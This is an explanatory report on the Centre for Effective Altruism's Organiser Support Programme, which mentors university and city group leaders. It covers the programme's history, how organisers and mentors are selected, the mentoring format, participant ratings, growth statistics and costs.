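# The Centre for Effective Altruism's Organiser Support Programme for university group leaders

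## What is the Organiser Support Programme, and how did it grow out of a programme for new groups?

The Organiser Support Programme (OSP) is a remote mentorship programme for people who run effective altruism groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that builds and supports the effective altruism community, runs it twice a year and pairs each participant with someone who has run a group before. Each pair spends about three weeks planning the coming semester, and many keep meeting until the semester ends. CEA names each round after the northern-hemisphere semester it serves, such as fall 2024.

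Effective altruism is a set of ideas and a movement. Its adherents try to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then to act on the answer. Much of their effort goes into global health, animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes, including any that advanced AI might cause. Many universities have a group that meets to discuss these ideas. The people who run these groups, usually student volunteers, are called organisers.

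The staple activity of such a group is the introductory fellowship, which, despite its name, is a course and provides no funding. CEA's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, the programme's current web page, defines it as lasting eight weeks. Participants work through one to two and a half hours of material in their own time and meet weekly in groups of four to eight, with a more experienced person moderating.

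### Why CEA supports student groups

CEA's main argument for supporting these groups is that they reach students who are still deciding what to do with their careers. In its November 2022 strategy, CEA added that universities supply a large share of the movement's new members, so student groups probably have an outsized influence on its culture. It also said that in-person friendships make people more likely to take significant action. CEA valued the organisers themselves too, who often went on to jobs it considers high-impact.

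Pijpers, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) argued in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* that most talented and altruistic people study outside the most prestigious universities, and that students at these other universities are less likely to come across effective altruism without a group. This supports running a cheap programme that many universities can join. Because many universities have already selected their students for talent, there might also be a case for concentrating on the most prestigious ones, and CEA did give those more intensive help.

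The most concrete evidence CEA has offered for the value of groups in general is a survey by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. *One of the Highest-Impact Things You Can Do As A Student?* (Benzo, 2025), a call for OSP applicants, cites it. The survey covered 217 people whom Open Philanthropy thought likely to have careers of unusually high altruistic value, judged by their effect on the long-term future. Most had first met effective altruism during their college years, and they named local groups more often than anything else as a contributor to their positive impact. This is decent evidence that groups matter to people who end up in such careers, but much weaker evidence about the typical group. The sample leaves out everyone who joined a group and then did nothing further, and some of the 217 would presumably have found the ideas another way.

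### UGAP, and the groups it did not fit

In 2021, CEA started its first mentorship programme of this kind, the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), for groups that barely existed yet. Jessica McCurdy, who went on to lead CEA's university groups team, wrote in a call for applicants, *[Applications Open] CEA's University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP)* (2022), that the aim was to take a group from "a couple of interested organizers" to a medium-sized one. Thirty groups had taken part in the semester before the call.

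UGAP gave each group a mentor, training, a guide to useful resources and a sample first-semester plan built around running an introductory fellowship. It usually also paid the main organisers a stipend. Mentors met their groups weekly during the busy opening weeks and every two weeks after that. CEA told prospective mentors that the default length was 15 weeks.

A standard package like this works when participants face the same problems, and new groups largely do. They have to find members, advertise a first fellowship and learn to lead a discussion. CEA believed it had a decent model of how to do those things, but it had no comparable model for a group in its fourth year.

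That gap became obvious in the summer of 2022, when CEA tried a two-week Starter Program ahead of UGAP. It was meant to give basic resources to more groups than UGAP had mentors for, and to help CEA learn enough about each group to decide whether UGAP suited it. Some were existing groups with new organisers. Representatives of 81 universities took part, and 56 of those groups went on to UGAP. In its retrospective that October, CEA reported that the harder problem had been finding common material that helped groups at different stages, not a shortage of mentors. More experienced organisers found the kickoff session repetitive, and CEA conceded that it was "much less sure about what the ideal model of a more advanced group is". Mentorship looked like a way around this, since a mentor can adapt to each group's situation, while a curriculum is written in advance.

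UGAP's own fall 2022 round gave similar evidence. According to CEA's *Retrospective*, 63 groups in 21 countries completed it, with about 112 organisers, of whom 104 received a stipend. The programme was meant for people who had never run a group, but perhaps 20% of the organisers had more experience than CEA expected. Various experienced organisers said that parts of the programme had not helped them. CEA did not publish how many said so or which parts they meant, so their feedback justifies little more than trying something different. The cohort as a whole rated the mentor meetings as the most valuable part of the programme.

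Established groups also had few other sources of support. In April 2022, CEA ended its programming for "focus" universities, a list of highly ranked ones, and passed the funding to Open Philanthropy, according to a post title in the archive of CEA's *Uni Groups Team*. By November, CEA admitted that it had few resources for groups that were not new. It decided to restrict UGAP to new and re-emerging groups from the next semester and to offer other groups mentorship separately.

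### The pilot

That separate offer was OSP, which CEA described on a web page recruiting the first mentors. CEA wrote there that the playbook for established groups was "currently pretty underdeveloped", so tailored advice seemed more promising than another set of general materials. Organisers at more established groups had also told CEA that mentorship was the most useful part of UGAP for them. CEA therefore designed the pilot to help such groups plan their semester and work through particular problems, with the amount of help depending on a group's experience and difficulties.

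CEA expected to have too few qualified mentors. It wanted mentors who had run university groups and knew something about community-building strategy, and it tentatively planned to pay them. It did not guarantee mentorship, and said it would prioritise the groups it judged could benefit most.

CEA's own accounts disagree about when this happened. Pijpers and colleagues, writing in September 2023, place a "very low touch pilot" in the spring semester of 2022. The earlier documents make spring 2023 far more likely:

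- The mentor page calls OSP a new pilot for "this upcoming semester", sets a deadline of 20 November 2022 for mentors, and has the pairings run from late December to around May.
- The Starter Program retrospective of October 2022 mentions support for existing groups only as something CEA was looking into.
- The UGAP retrospective, from February 2023, has CEA piloting OSP at that moment.

There may have been an informal trial a year earlier, but nothing CEA wrote in 2022 mentions one. The simplest explanation is that the year in the later review is wrong.

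The spring 2023 round of OSP was large for a pilot. Pijpers and colleagues count 70 participants from 57 groups, compared with 33 from 26 groups in UGAP. (CEA had earlier put that UGAP cohort at 42 organisers, 33 of them with stipends, so the later count may include only the paid ones.) OSP had received 76 applications, so the rule about priority cannot have kept many people out. CEA seems to have coped with the shortage of mentors partly by keeping the support light.

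### Two programmes become one

The two programmes ran side by side during 2023. The table's figures come from Pijpers and colleagues, except for UGAP's length, which comes from CEA's page for mentors.

| | UGAP | OSP |
|---|---|---|
| Intended groups | New groups, and old ones starting again | Existing groups, especially those with many new organisers |
| Length | 15 weeks by default | Three weeks, with the option of continuing |
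| Support | Mentor, resources and training | Mentor, resources and training |
| Stipend | For some organisers (36 of 43 in fall 2023) | None |
| Spring 2023 | 54 applications, 33 participants | 76 applications, 70 participants |
| Fall 2023 | 85 applications, 43 participants | 62 applications, 68 participants |

Apart from length and money, the differences between OSP and UGAP had become small. In fall 2023 OSP had more participants than applications, and one plausible reason is that CEA moved some UGAP applicants to OSP. Pijpers and colleagues were by then considering merging the two programmes to simplify applications and reduce confusion.

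It came within weeks, on 3 November 2023, when Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) presented OSP as "the follow-up program to UGAP" in *[Applications Open] CEA's Organizer Support Program (OSP) & University Group Organizer Retreat* and said most organisers would get mentorship for the whole semester. (Joris is Pijpers's forum name.) In its review of the following year, CEA (2024) said the reason was to reduce overhead. New groups kept the parts of UGAP designed for them, including the sample first-semester plan and the training for people about to lead a fellowship.

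CEA suspended guaranteed stipends for organisers of new groups because it believed the money could do more good elsewhere, and called the decision difficult. It continued to pay for groups' ordinary expenses, such as food, books and banners, but spent less on them. Its expense grants to university groups fell from $329,809 across 91 groups between August 2022 and June 2023 to $122,077 across 52 groups in the same months a year later. Pijpers and colleagues had already written that funding had decreased across the field, which had led them to raise their standards for the organisers they supported.

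CEA had also been unsure whether stipends worked. In the UGAP retrospective, it said it was still trying to work out how much they mattered and to whom, and suggested that organisers might in future have to opt in or show need. The merged programme has never brought them back. CEA states on its current page that OSP does not pay organisers, and asks anyone who could not apply for this reason to get in touch.

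### An argument about paid organisers and reasoning norms

In 2023, a few months before the merger, Dave Banerjee criticised the practice of paying students to run groups. He had just resigned as president of the effective altruism group at Columbia University. His criticism was about university groups in general, not OSP, which paid no stipend. He drew on his time at Columbia and on conversations with organisers at other selective American universities, and said he did not have a complete picture.

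Banerjee argued that other students run clubs without pay, that his own pay as an organiser had been far too high, and that it had not made him take the role more seriously. He suspected the same was true of other organisers, since most he knew of came from wealthy families. He suggested paying only those in need, cutting the hourly rate sharply, or ending pay altogether if a survey of paid organisers showed it had little effect.

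Banerjee also criticised how students came to hold their views. Almost every highly engaged member he knew had concluded that AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from advanced AI, was the world's most pressing problem, and he doubted that many had carefully compared the alternatives. He thought introductory fellowships contributed to this because enthusiastic, inexperienced facilitators pushed the later weeks of the course, on catastrophic risk and AI. In his account, people drawn to global health or animal welfare decided there was no place for them and left, so over time the group would contain only one kind of member. He acknowledged that he might be overestimating the facilitators' influence, and that those who stayed may have held compatible views from the start.

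McCurdy replied in a personal capacity and agreed with much of it. She said her team also worried about reasoning norms and screened for them. Interviewers put counterarguments to applicants, and the team most often turned groups away because their organisers agreed with the ideas without really understanding them. She admitted that the screening made mistakes. She also pointed out that most pay for organisers came from a separate Open Philanthropy fellowship that CEA had no part in. CEA's own smaller stipends had become opt-in, and it held back some of the money until organisers had done the work. She was considering dropping these stipends, but one had helped her at college. She had worked several part-time jobs, and the stipend let her spend those hours on her group instead. In her last semester she no longer needed it and declined it.

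The two personal accounts are compatible. Pay adds organising hours mainly when a student would otherwise be working another job, which is why both of them had sympathy for paying according to need. McCurdy's practical objection was that need is hard to verify. The end of the stipends a few months later is consistent with Banerjee's advice, but CEA had had doubts since at least February and gave a different reason, so there is little reason to credit him with the change. The disagreement about reasoning norms is harder to settle, because screening organisers for understanding doesn't guarantee that the members they teach will weigh the options for themselves.

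### AI safety groups leave, city and national groups join

In the same discussion, another commenter proposed a separate movement for AI safety, so that effective altruism could stay focused on its broader question. CEA's programmes started out in the opposite direction but soon moved roughly towards this approach.

For the fall 2023 round, CEA admitted a few AI safety groups to OSP to test whether the programme was useful to them. These student groups work only on AI safety and may have no connection to effective altruism. CEA then developed a parallel version for them, the Fieldbuilder Support Program, and hired Agustín Covarrubias in February 2024 to work on it. In August 2024, Covarrubias and a co-founder, Neav Topaz, moved the work to a new independent organisation, Kairos. The first round under Kairos accepted 35 applicants from 31 groups. CEA said the split was meant to keep its own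 focus on "principles-first" groups, which start from effective altruism's general question rather than a single cause. By 2026, CEA was directing AI safety organisers to Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship.

CEA extended OSP to groups outside universities in 2025. In the form for the spring round, *Apply for OSP Spring '25!*, CEA still described OSP as a programme for university groups. That June, in the call for the fall round, Benzo also invited organisers of city and national groups, but acknowledged that the programme follows the academic calendar. CEA's *City & National Organiser Support Programme (C&N OSP)* describes a season plan instead of a semester plan, but otherwise much the same support as students get.

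The programme has grown a good deal since. OSP accepted organisers from 66 groups in 25 countries in fall 2024. A year later CEA counted 119 groups in 45 countries, some of them presumably city and national groups. (CEA's current page gives 43 countries for more than 600 organisers, which is hard to square with 45 in a single round.)

The latest round with published dates is fall 2026. Applications closed on 14 June and the programme began on 11 July. The deadlines for the previous three spring rounds all fell between 12 and 17 November, so a call for spring 2027 would normally have appeared by now, but no public announcement of one has been found as of early December 2026.

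## How are organisers and mentors chosen, and what does the mentorship involve?

Organisers applied to the fall 2026 round through an online form, which CEA expected to take 15 to 25 minutes. CEA then emailed them a link to Willo, a service for recorded interviews, where they spent another 30 to 40 minutes recording answers to four short questions. CEA asked applicants to spend no more than an hour and a half on both parts (*Apply for OSP Fall '26!*, 2026). Everyone who wanted a mentor had to apply separately, even if others from their group were applying, and CEA recommended that all of a group's main organisers apply.

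A member of CEA's team then reviewed the answers and could arrange a short call before deciding. CEA planned to send decisions on 29 June, 15 days after the deadline. It might also use the answers when deciding on a grant for the group, and might let the organiser skip a stage of the grant application.

CEA had used the same two parts in *Apply for OSP Spring '25!* and *Apply for OSP Fall '25!* (2025). The process was once much shorter for people CEA already knew. In November 2023, Joris and colleagues said it would take only a few minutes for anyone who had been through UGAP or OSP, or held Open Philanthropy's fellowship for university organisers.

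### What CEA looks for

CEA expects organisers to benefit most if they have spent at least 20 hours engaging with effective altruism "in a high-quality way" and their group is aiming to run an introductory fellowship, or something like it, that semester.

Completing an introductory fellowship is roughly enough to meet the 20-hour criterion, since eight weeks of reading and discussion, at the lengths CEA gives, take 16 to 32 hours. But CEA also screens for familiarity with the ideas and the potential to lead difficult discussions about them. Applicants don't need to be comfortable leading a discussion yet, as long as a workshop could get them there. CEA may want recorded answers because talking about an idea is closer to leading a discussion than writing about it is.

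After its 2022 Starter Program, which had a lower bar for organisers, CEA concluded that it might have been too encouraging to a few groups whose main organisers needed to learn more before starting a group.

The fellowship criterion exists mostly because OSP takes time that organisers could spend on their group. CEA therefore advises anyone who might not manage to run a fellowship to skip the programme and run something lighter, such as a book club.

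In their 2023 review, Pijpers and colleagues wrote that some of the applicants they turned down had sent incomplete applications, and others seemed better suited to something other than community building. But most were not yet able or comfortable enough to discuss complicated ideas in effective altruism, and the team thought they should learn more first. This fits McCurdy's account of the screening.

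Pijpers and colleagues acknowledged that they had wrongly accepted some applicants and wrongly rejected others. They planned to check that winter how well their assessments of applicants matched what the organisers later achieved. This is the right test of a selection process, but the team's review a year later gave no result. Without one, it is hard to know whether the screening selects better organisers or just more articulate ones.

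### How many applicants get in

CEA's two annual reviews cover four rounds. The 2023 figures count participants in OSP alone. The 2024 figures, from after the merger with UGAP, count accepted organisers, and the applications include people re-enrolling.

| Round | Applications | Participants or accepted organisers | Their groups | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 76 | 70 | 57 | 92% |
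| Fall 2023 | 62 | 68 | 52 | Not meaningful |
| Spring 2024 | 123 | 98 | 63 | 80% |
| Fall 2024 | 128 | 97 | 66 | 76% |

OSP's acceptance rate fell after the merger, probably mostly because the mix of applicants changed. Pijpers and colleagues gave several reasons why OSP had accepted a larger share of applicants than UGAP in 2023. They had advertised it less publicly, it paid no stipend, its applicants were generally more experienced, and they could stop the mentoring after three weeks if resources were short. From 2024, people who would previously have applied to UGAP applied to OSP instead. Across both programmes in spring 2023, 130 applications led to 103 participants (79%), almost the same share as a year later.

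In their 2024 review, Pijpers and colleagues said that 189 organisers took part that year. The two rounds accepted 195 in total, so if the 189 are all different people, at most six took part in both. Most organisers therefore seem to have received only one round of help from OSP.

### From the kick-off to the end of the semester

CEA matched accepted organisers with mentors and opened the fall 2026 round with a one-hour kick-off. Each organiser then had at least three one-hour calls with their mentor, normally one a week and ideally before the semester started. Together they worked through a planning document, setting goals for the group and deciding how to reach them. Organisers could also attend four one-hour workshops. CEA says its workshops and written resources cover topics including event design, outreach and leading a fellowship.

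The compulsory part therefore takes four hours, and attending every workshop brings the total to eight. The application adds about an hour. These figures exclude the time an organiser spends on the plan between calls.

Most mentees continue past the minimum. CEA recommends weekly or fortnightly check-ins for the rest of the round, and Benzo described the longer option as lasting five months. On its fall 2026 page for prospective mentors, CEA (2026) expected 70% of mentees to receive mentoring for the whole semester, so its description of OSP as a three-week programme fits only about three in ten participants. CEA does not say how long the check-ins are, but if they last an hour, fortnightly calls for the remainder of the five months would add about nine hours, roughly tripling the minimum mentoring time.

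Organisers of new groups also get the sample plan, resource guide and fellowship training that CEA carried over from UGAP. In *Launch and Grow Your University Group* (2024), its call for the fall 2024 round, CEA also promised them mentoring tailored to launching a group. Benzo had different aims for organisers of existing groups, such as doubling the membership or running a first activity for people who have finished the introductory course.

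The best description of what mentors do comes from UGAP, which had a similar format. Participants in the fall 2022 round told CEA that they most valued feedback on their group's strategy, someone to consult about practical problems, accountability, and emotional support. A mentor can provide the last two without special knowledge of the group.

### How CEA finds, trains and pays mentors

Mentors apply through their own form. CEA's *Apply to be an OSP mentor!* (2026) said that for fall 2026 most applicants would only need to complete this form, although CEA might ask for more information or hold a short interview. Late applicants received a slight scoring penalty. CEA paired mentors with organisers in the week of 22 June and asked mentors to answer messages quickly that week. Organisers were due to get their decisions a week later, so CEA presumably had most of the pairs in mind by then.

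Most mentors have run groups themselves, and for spring 2026 CEA asked for at least a year's experience. The staff member who now runs OSP led the effective altruism group in Manchester for two years, had an OSP mentor for one of those years, and later mentored more than ten groups.

Mentors train at a single online event at the start of the round, where they meet each other and learn how OSP works and how to mentor organisers. CEA then asks them to complete a monthly survey. It uses the answers to see when mentors are meeting their mentees, work out their stipends and find groups that need more help. Mentors can also book short calls with staff about any problems.

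This monitoring is fairly light. CEA should notice if a mentor has stopped holding meetings, but it will learn little from mentors about the quality of their own advice. It has to rely more on participants for that, and it surveys them separately.

Paying mentors does not seem to be one of the university groups team's bigger costs. When a reader asked in 2024 what the team spent, Pijpers listed its largest costs in rough order, without amounts: staff, grants for groups' expenses, retreats and the internship programme, and then reimbursements for OSP mentors.

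The 2024 figures don't clearly show the shortage of mentors that CEA had expected before the pilot. That spring it had 27 mentors but only 15 applications, presumably because many mentors continued from earlier rounds without reapplying. In the fall it received 33 applications and accepted 23. According to CEA's *Apply to mentor university groups* (2026), CEA extended the deadline for spring 2027 mentors from 23 to 29 November 2026. It may have wanted more applicants, but there could be other reasons. The page describes the same duties for mentors in the spring 2027 round, again with 70% of mentees continuing all semester.

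### Matching and workload

In a UGAP round before OSP existed, CEA made some poor matches between mentors and groups because it knew too little about the groups. Some mentors were better at getting a group organised and others at overall strategy, and CEA wanted to give each group a mentor who was strong where it was weak. It hoped to learn more about the groups through a mentor call during the Starter Program, but combining screening with advice worked badly, and some organisers felt they were being interviewed. By fall 2022, CEA was matching based on experience, strengths and a guess about who would get along.

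After the spring 2023 round, Pijpers and colleagues gave more weight to time zones when matching people, which matters when a few dozen mentors serve groups on several continents. They also asked mentors and mentees to reflect on the match after three meetings and say if they wanted to switch. This helps only people who continue past the minimum programme, which is over by then. Early survey results suggested that the matches had improved.

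The fall 2024 round had 23 mentors for 97 organisers from 66 groups, or about 4.2 organisers and 2.9 groups per mentor. During the first three weeks, the average mentor would have spent a little over four hours a week on calls if every organiser had a separate one, or closer to three if organisers from the same group shared one, which is manageable alongside a degree or a job.

### A former mentor's criticisms

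In an essay on the effective altruism movement's online forum, a former OSP mentor passed on anecdotal reports that some mentors had as many as 15 mentees, which took up nearly half their working hours. Those figures are consistent with each other, since 15 one-hour calls a week plus some preparation would fill close to half of a normal working week. The fall 2024 average doesn't rule out such cases, because one mentor could have had 15 of the 97 organisers while the other 22 mentors averaged fewer than four.

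The essay cited Banerjee's account of Columbia but was mainly about the wider problem of uneven reasoning standards across effective altruism groups. Its author thought that groups relied too much on organisers happening to be good at the job without training, that those who most needed support often received the least, and that one-to-one mentoring was an expensive way to reach them. The author proposed a fellowship and a podcast on community building, but admitted to having little data.

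The author observed that CEA did not hold OSP mentors to a very strict common approach, so the quality of mentoring could vary. The author also observed that the advice tended to be much the same for groups around the world, with minor adaptations. Both could be true if mentors draw on the same ideas about running a group but differ in how well they explain them, how much time they have and how closely they follow up.

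The author found it reassuring that organisers' problems were predictable enough for a common answer, and did not see the similarity as a fault. The author wanted a more deliberate framework that mentors could adapt and improve over time.

This is reasonable for new groups but harder to justify for established ones, because CEA meant to tailor its help to them and originally expected to offer most of them one of four types of mentorship. If established groups now get roughly the same advice as everyone else, either CEA has since learned what works for them or the mentoring is less tailored than it intended. The essay doesn't distinguish between new and established groups, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

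CEA revised its shared materials for fall 2024. Pijpers and colleagues reworked the guides for participants and mentors, wrote new advice on mentoring, simplified the mentor check-ins and restructured the semester planning template. They credited feedback from a form and user interviews, and nothing links the changes to the essay. Better guides should reduce the differences between mentors, and a better template gives each pair a shared starting point. Neither reduces the workload of a mentor with 15 mentees, and CEA has published only total numbers of mentors, not how many organisers each one takes on.

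CEA has also tried giving some groups more mentoring time. Mentoring began earlier at the ten universities in Early OSP, the more intensive version of the programme, according to CEA's *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*.

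## What do the published ratings and reports show about the programme's effects?

CEA has published survey scores from OSP's participants and rough counts of the students who take part in the groups it supports. A potential donor or organiser would most like to know the programme's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If ten students finish a group's fellowship and eight would have done so without a mentor, the mentor's effect is two extra students finishing. CEA can count how many students finish, but it has to estimate how many would have finished without a mentor.

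### How participants rated OSP

CEA usually uses a score called likelihood to recommend (LTR), for which surveyed participants rate out of 10 how likely they are to recommend the programme. Pijpers and colleagues wrote in 2023 that LTR was not the best measure of value or impact, but that it helped them compare programmes over time and gauge satisfaction.

| Survey | LTR for OSP | Rating of mentors | Number of answers |
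|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023, mid-semester | 7.97 | 8.74 | 35 of 70 on mentors |
| Spring 2023, end of round | 7.29 | Not published | 34 of 70 |
| Fall 2023, week three | 8.84 | 9.44 | 43 of 68 on mentors |
| 2024 | 9.1 | Not published | Not published |
| Undated, on the fall 2026 web page | Not published | 9.4 | Not published |

The 2023 figures come from Pijpers and colleagues. The 9.1 figure comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) 2024 update on its university pilot, and the last mentor rating comes from CEA's current page.

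The score of 7.29 was low by CEA's standards. A summit for organisers that May scored 7.68, which Pijpers and colleagues described as relatively low for that kind of event. UGAP scored 8.94 at the end of the same semester, based on ratings from 19 of 33 participants. But UGAP lasted longer, paid many of its organisers and served beginners, so the gap doesn't show that OSP's mentors were worse.

By the next round OSP's score had risen to 8.84. CEA had improved its matching and its guides, which may well have helped, but it had also surveyed people earlier. People in week three have just finished planning and don't yet know how their plans will turn out. In spring 2023 the score fell by 0.68 between the middle and the end of the semester, not much less than the 0.87 it gained between rounds. But UGAP's score barely moved during the same semester (9.00 to 8.94), so later surveys don't always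 produce lower scores. An end-of-round score for fall 2023 would give a fairer comparison, but CEA does not seem to have published one.

The further rise to 9.1 in 2024 probably means very little, because by then OSP had absorbed UGAP, whose participants had always given higher scores. Averaging the two programmes' fall 2023 scores, weighted by number of participants, gives about 9.0.

Pijpers and colleagues pointed out another problem with the mentor ratings. In spring 2023 they asked how likely people were to recommend their mentor, and in the fall they asked how satisfied people were with their mentor overall. Wording can matter a lot. At the end of spring 2023, UGAP's participants gave the programme 8.94 for likelihood to recommend but only 7.92 for satisfaction. If people answer questions about mentors in the same way, the change of wording would have hidden some of the improvement.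 But OSP's participants gave 7.29 on both questions, so it's hard to be confident. The 9.4 on CEA's current page might be the fall 2023 score rounded down, a newer score or an average over several rounds.

About half of the participants did not answer the spring 2023 surveys. If the 36 people who did not answer the final survey would have given an average score of 5, the average for all participants would have been about 6.1. It would be wrong to assume they were that unhappy, but people who had stopped meeting their mentor were presumably less likely to respond.

 

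Missing responses could have skewed the later surveys less. Even if the 25 people who did not rate their mentor in fall 2023 would have given an average of 6, the overall mentor rating would still have been about 8.2. Most participants therefore probably like their mentors, but the ratings don't show whether the mentors' advice made a difference.

### What organisers think they would have done otherwise

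In November 2025, while recruiting for the next round, CEA published current participants' descriptions of what their semester plans would look like without OSP. Several said they would not have run their group at all. Others said they would not have known where to start, or expected that their plans would have been less organised and often unfinished. CEA added that some groups had switched to fewer, better-planned events and more one-to-one conversations. It did not say how many people had answered, or how many thought they would have managed just as well alone.

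The testimonials on CEA's current page are similar. João Lucas of impactRIO believes his group would not exist without OSP, or would have been about a fifth as impactful if it did. An organiser at Ashoka University says they would have been "completely lost" without it. The November answers include the same words, so the two sets of quotations overlap.

CEA also invited past and current participants to comment on the November post, and three people left favourable comments. One was a former mentee about to become a mentor, who had tried to score the benefits of mentoring during their first year. They gave accountability 15 points, the support of another person in the movement 11, high-level strategy and day-to-day strategy 10 each, and problem-solving 8. They called the numbers arbitrary, but the scores fit what UGAP's participants had said they valued. Another commenter singled out the email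 templates and the instructions for sending them in bulk, which CEA could give to groups without a mentor.

CEA chose most of these quotations to attract applicants. They are good evidence that OSP made a large difference to some organisers, but we can't tell from them how common that was.

CEA came closer to an answer with UGAP. After the fall 2022 round, CEA asked organisers what their semester would have looked like without the programme, and counted the most frequent answers among the 20 people who replied:

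- 10 expected the same semester or a very similar one.
- 11 would still have run a fellowship.
- 6 would not have run a fellowship.
- 3 would not have been organisers.
- Almost all would have felt less supported or less confident.

The answers overlap because the question was open-ended. Half of these organisers expected little to change, even though UGAP was mainly for new groups, where a mentor is most likely to determine whether anything happens. The share who would have stopped without help is probably smaller among established groups. Still, if six in 20 is typical, UGAP was responsible for many fellowships.

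Twenty people is less than a fifth of the roughly 112 organisers in that round. Even if they were a random sample, the true share who would not have run a fellowship could plausibly be between 15% and 52%. Organisers may also misjudge what they would have done without the programme. Some might exaggerate the difference it made because they are grateful to a mentor, and others might forget that the advice they absorbed came from one. If an organiser had given up, another student might also have taken over.

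### An estimate of highly engaged members

CEA has mostly measured member outcomes by counting highly engaged members, loosely meaning those who take effective altruism seriously enough to act on it. Organisers of 27 of the 63 UGAP groups in fall 2022 reported 104 to 119 such members, of whom 55 to 66 had become highly engaged that semester.

CEA suspected that organisers overestimated these numbers and perhaps also their group's part in them. Its own "very, very rough guess" was 15 to 25 counterfactual highly engaged members. In a footnote, CEA explained that this estimate compared a world with the groups to one without them. It did not measure the effect of joining UGAP, since many of the groups would have existed anyway.

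If three in ten groups would have run no fellowship without UGAP, in line with the survey, and so would have produced no new highly engaged members, a crude estimate is that UGAP accounts for roughly five to eight of the 15 to 25 new highly engaged members. The real number could be higher, since mentoring may have improved the other groups too, and CEA's guess seems to cover only the 27 groups that answered. It could be lower if other students would have started fellowships.

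CEA said it was quite happy with its estimate given the staff time involved, which was about 0.9 of a full-time position including a retreat. That figure excludes the mentors' time and the stipends for 104 organisers. Whether the return was good depends mainly on what the highly engaged members went on to do. CEA was sceptical of its measure of high engagement because the definition does not specify which actions matter and organisers interpret it very differently, but it used the measure because it had nothing better at the time.

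In the same survey, 51 of 54 organisers said they would host another fellowship, and the other three said maybe. CEA also gave groups a quiz to test what their fellows had understood. The fellows scored above the baseline, but CEA thought they should have done better because the questions were fairly easy.

### Growth between 2024 and 2025

*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026), a review of how many people took part in CEA's programmes, gives more recent, approximate counts for groups in what CEA calls its scalable support programme. The fourth column below shows the growth recalculated from those counts.

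| Scalable support groups | 2024 | 2025 | Growth from the counts | Growth as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People attending introductory events | About 1,000 | About 1,500 | 50% | 50% |
| Graduates of introductory fellowships | About 650 | About 700 | 8% | 9% |
| Highly engaged members | About 200 | About 275 | 38% | 135% |

Rounding can explain the small difference for fellowship graduates, but the 135% for highly engaged members is a mistake. CEA seems to have divided the 2025 figure by the 2024 figure and forgotten to subtract 100%, which would make the real growth 35% before rounding. Two rows for the ten selective universities contain the same mistake. *CEA is growing again* still showed the wrong figures in November 2026. The headline growth of 25% in people "committing to impact" is unaffected, since it follows from separate totals of about 3,900 and 4,900.

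Scalable support includes more than OSP. In its 2024 update, the Centre for Effective Altruism called OSP the flagship of its scalable programmes, which also included retreats, a newsletter and an online resource centre. Any group can read a newsletter, so the groups that CEA counts as receiving scalable support are probably mostly those in OSP. But Li and colleagues do not define the category, say how many groups it contains, or say whether it includes the city and national groups that OSP began to admit in 2025.

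This makes it hard to tell whether groups got better or CEA simply supported more of them. Li and colleagues say the number of groups rose. OSP's fall round alone grew from 66 groups to 119 (80%), while the number of fellowship graduates rose by only 8%. Unless many of the added groups fall outside the count, the average group had fewer graduates in 2025 than the year before. New groups tend to be small, so this would not be surprising or necessarily bad. But it means the growth is better evidence of OSP's reach than of its effect on each group.

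The totals also look less impressive over a longer period. In 2022, almost 700 people completed a fellowship at the 63 groups in UGAP's fall round, about as many as completed one across all of CEA's scalable support groups in 2025. CEA may have collected the two figures differently, but the comparison is consistent with Li and colleagues' description of 2025 as a recovery after two years of moderate decline across most of CEA's programmes.

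According to the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) from CEA's parent charity, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), OSP supported more than 100 university groups that year. If the 2025 counts cover a similar number of groups, the average group had at most seven fellowship graduates and fewer than three highly engaged members.

Even those few can't all be attributed to OSP, because CEA selects groups that plan to run a fellowship and organisers who already know the ideas. Such groups would probably have produced more graduates than average without any mentoring. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* raises the same problem with MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field anyway. Everyone who joins OSP is also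 willing to work without a stipend from CEA.

### CEA's evaluation work

CEA has hinted at stronger evidence than it has published. Pijpers and colleagues said in a footnote to their 2023 review that they were collecting data on whether people had worked for effective altruism organisations, received career advice from the charity 80,000 Hours or taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of their income. Early data suggested that the pledges and advice calls of even a small portion of respondents were enough to justify the programmes' costs. They also warned of "many tricky counterfactuals" and did not publish the numbers.

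A year later, Pijpers and colleagues reported that they had devoted about 0.3 of a full-time position to evaluation and now understood the scale of OSP's impact much better, but they did not say what that scale was.

In February 2026, Li and colleagues said that CEA's growth model did not yet estimate counterfactual impact. The model includes a count of people in high-impact jobs who had taken part in CEA's programmes during the previous three years. That count grew from about 2,250 to 2,700. CEA finds these people through public LinkedIn data and does not claim to have caused their career changes. The count would also miss many of the people OSP is meant to help, because CEA does not systematically collect the names of those who attend a group's introductory events.

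Rory Fenton, who had joined CEA the month before to build its evaluation work, commented that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority, but that he was still learning. In *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA's chief executive, Zach, and chief of staff, Oscar, likewise wrote that CEA needed better evaluation to judge its cost-effectiveness. As of early December 2026, no later evaluation of OSP has been found, nor any study comparing its participants with similar organisers who did not take part.

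### What the programme costs

On 1 November 2024, a reader, Jason, asked the university groups team for its total spending over the period of its latest review. He argued that the figure would help small donors judge cost-effectiveness, show people with similar projects how good they had to be to attract funding, and inform debate about the team's choices, such as giving priority to highly selective universities. Pijpers ranked the main costs and said he would try to share more. On 10 December he wrote that he had not prioritised the question but still planned to answer it. No later answer with a total has been found.

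CEA budgeted $1,260,191 for its university groups team in 2023, although CEA as a whole was spending about 20% less than planned that year. The team's work also included UGAP, retreats and grants to groups, so OSP must have cost considerably less.

Later sources are too broad to help much. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF)* (2023) records a grant of $710,042, and its *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF USA)* (2023) records another of $276,127 made at the same time. Both grants went to CEA's wider Groups team, which also supports groups outside universities, and neither record gives the team's total spending. Zach and Oscar put CEA's operating costs for 2025 at $21.8 million but did not list OSP's costs separately.

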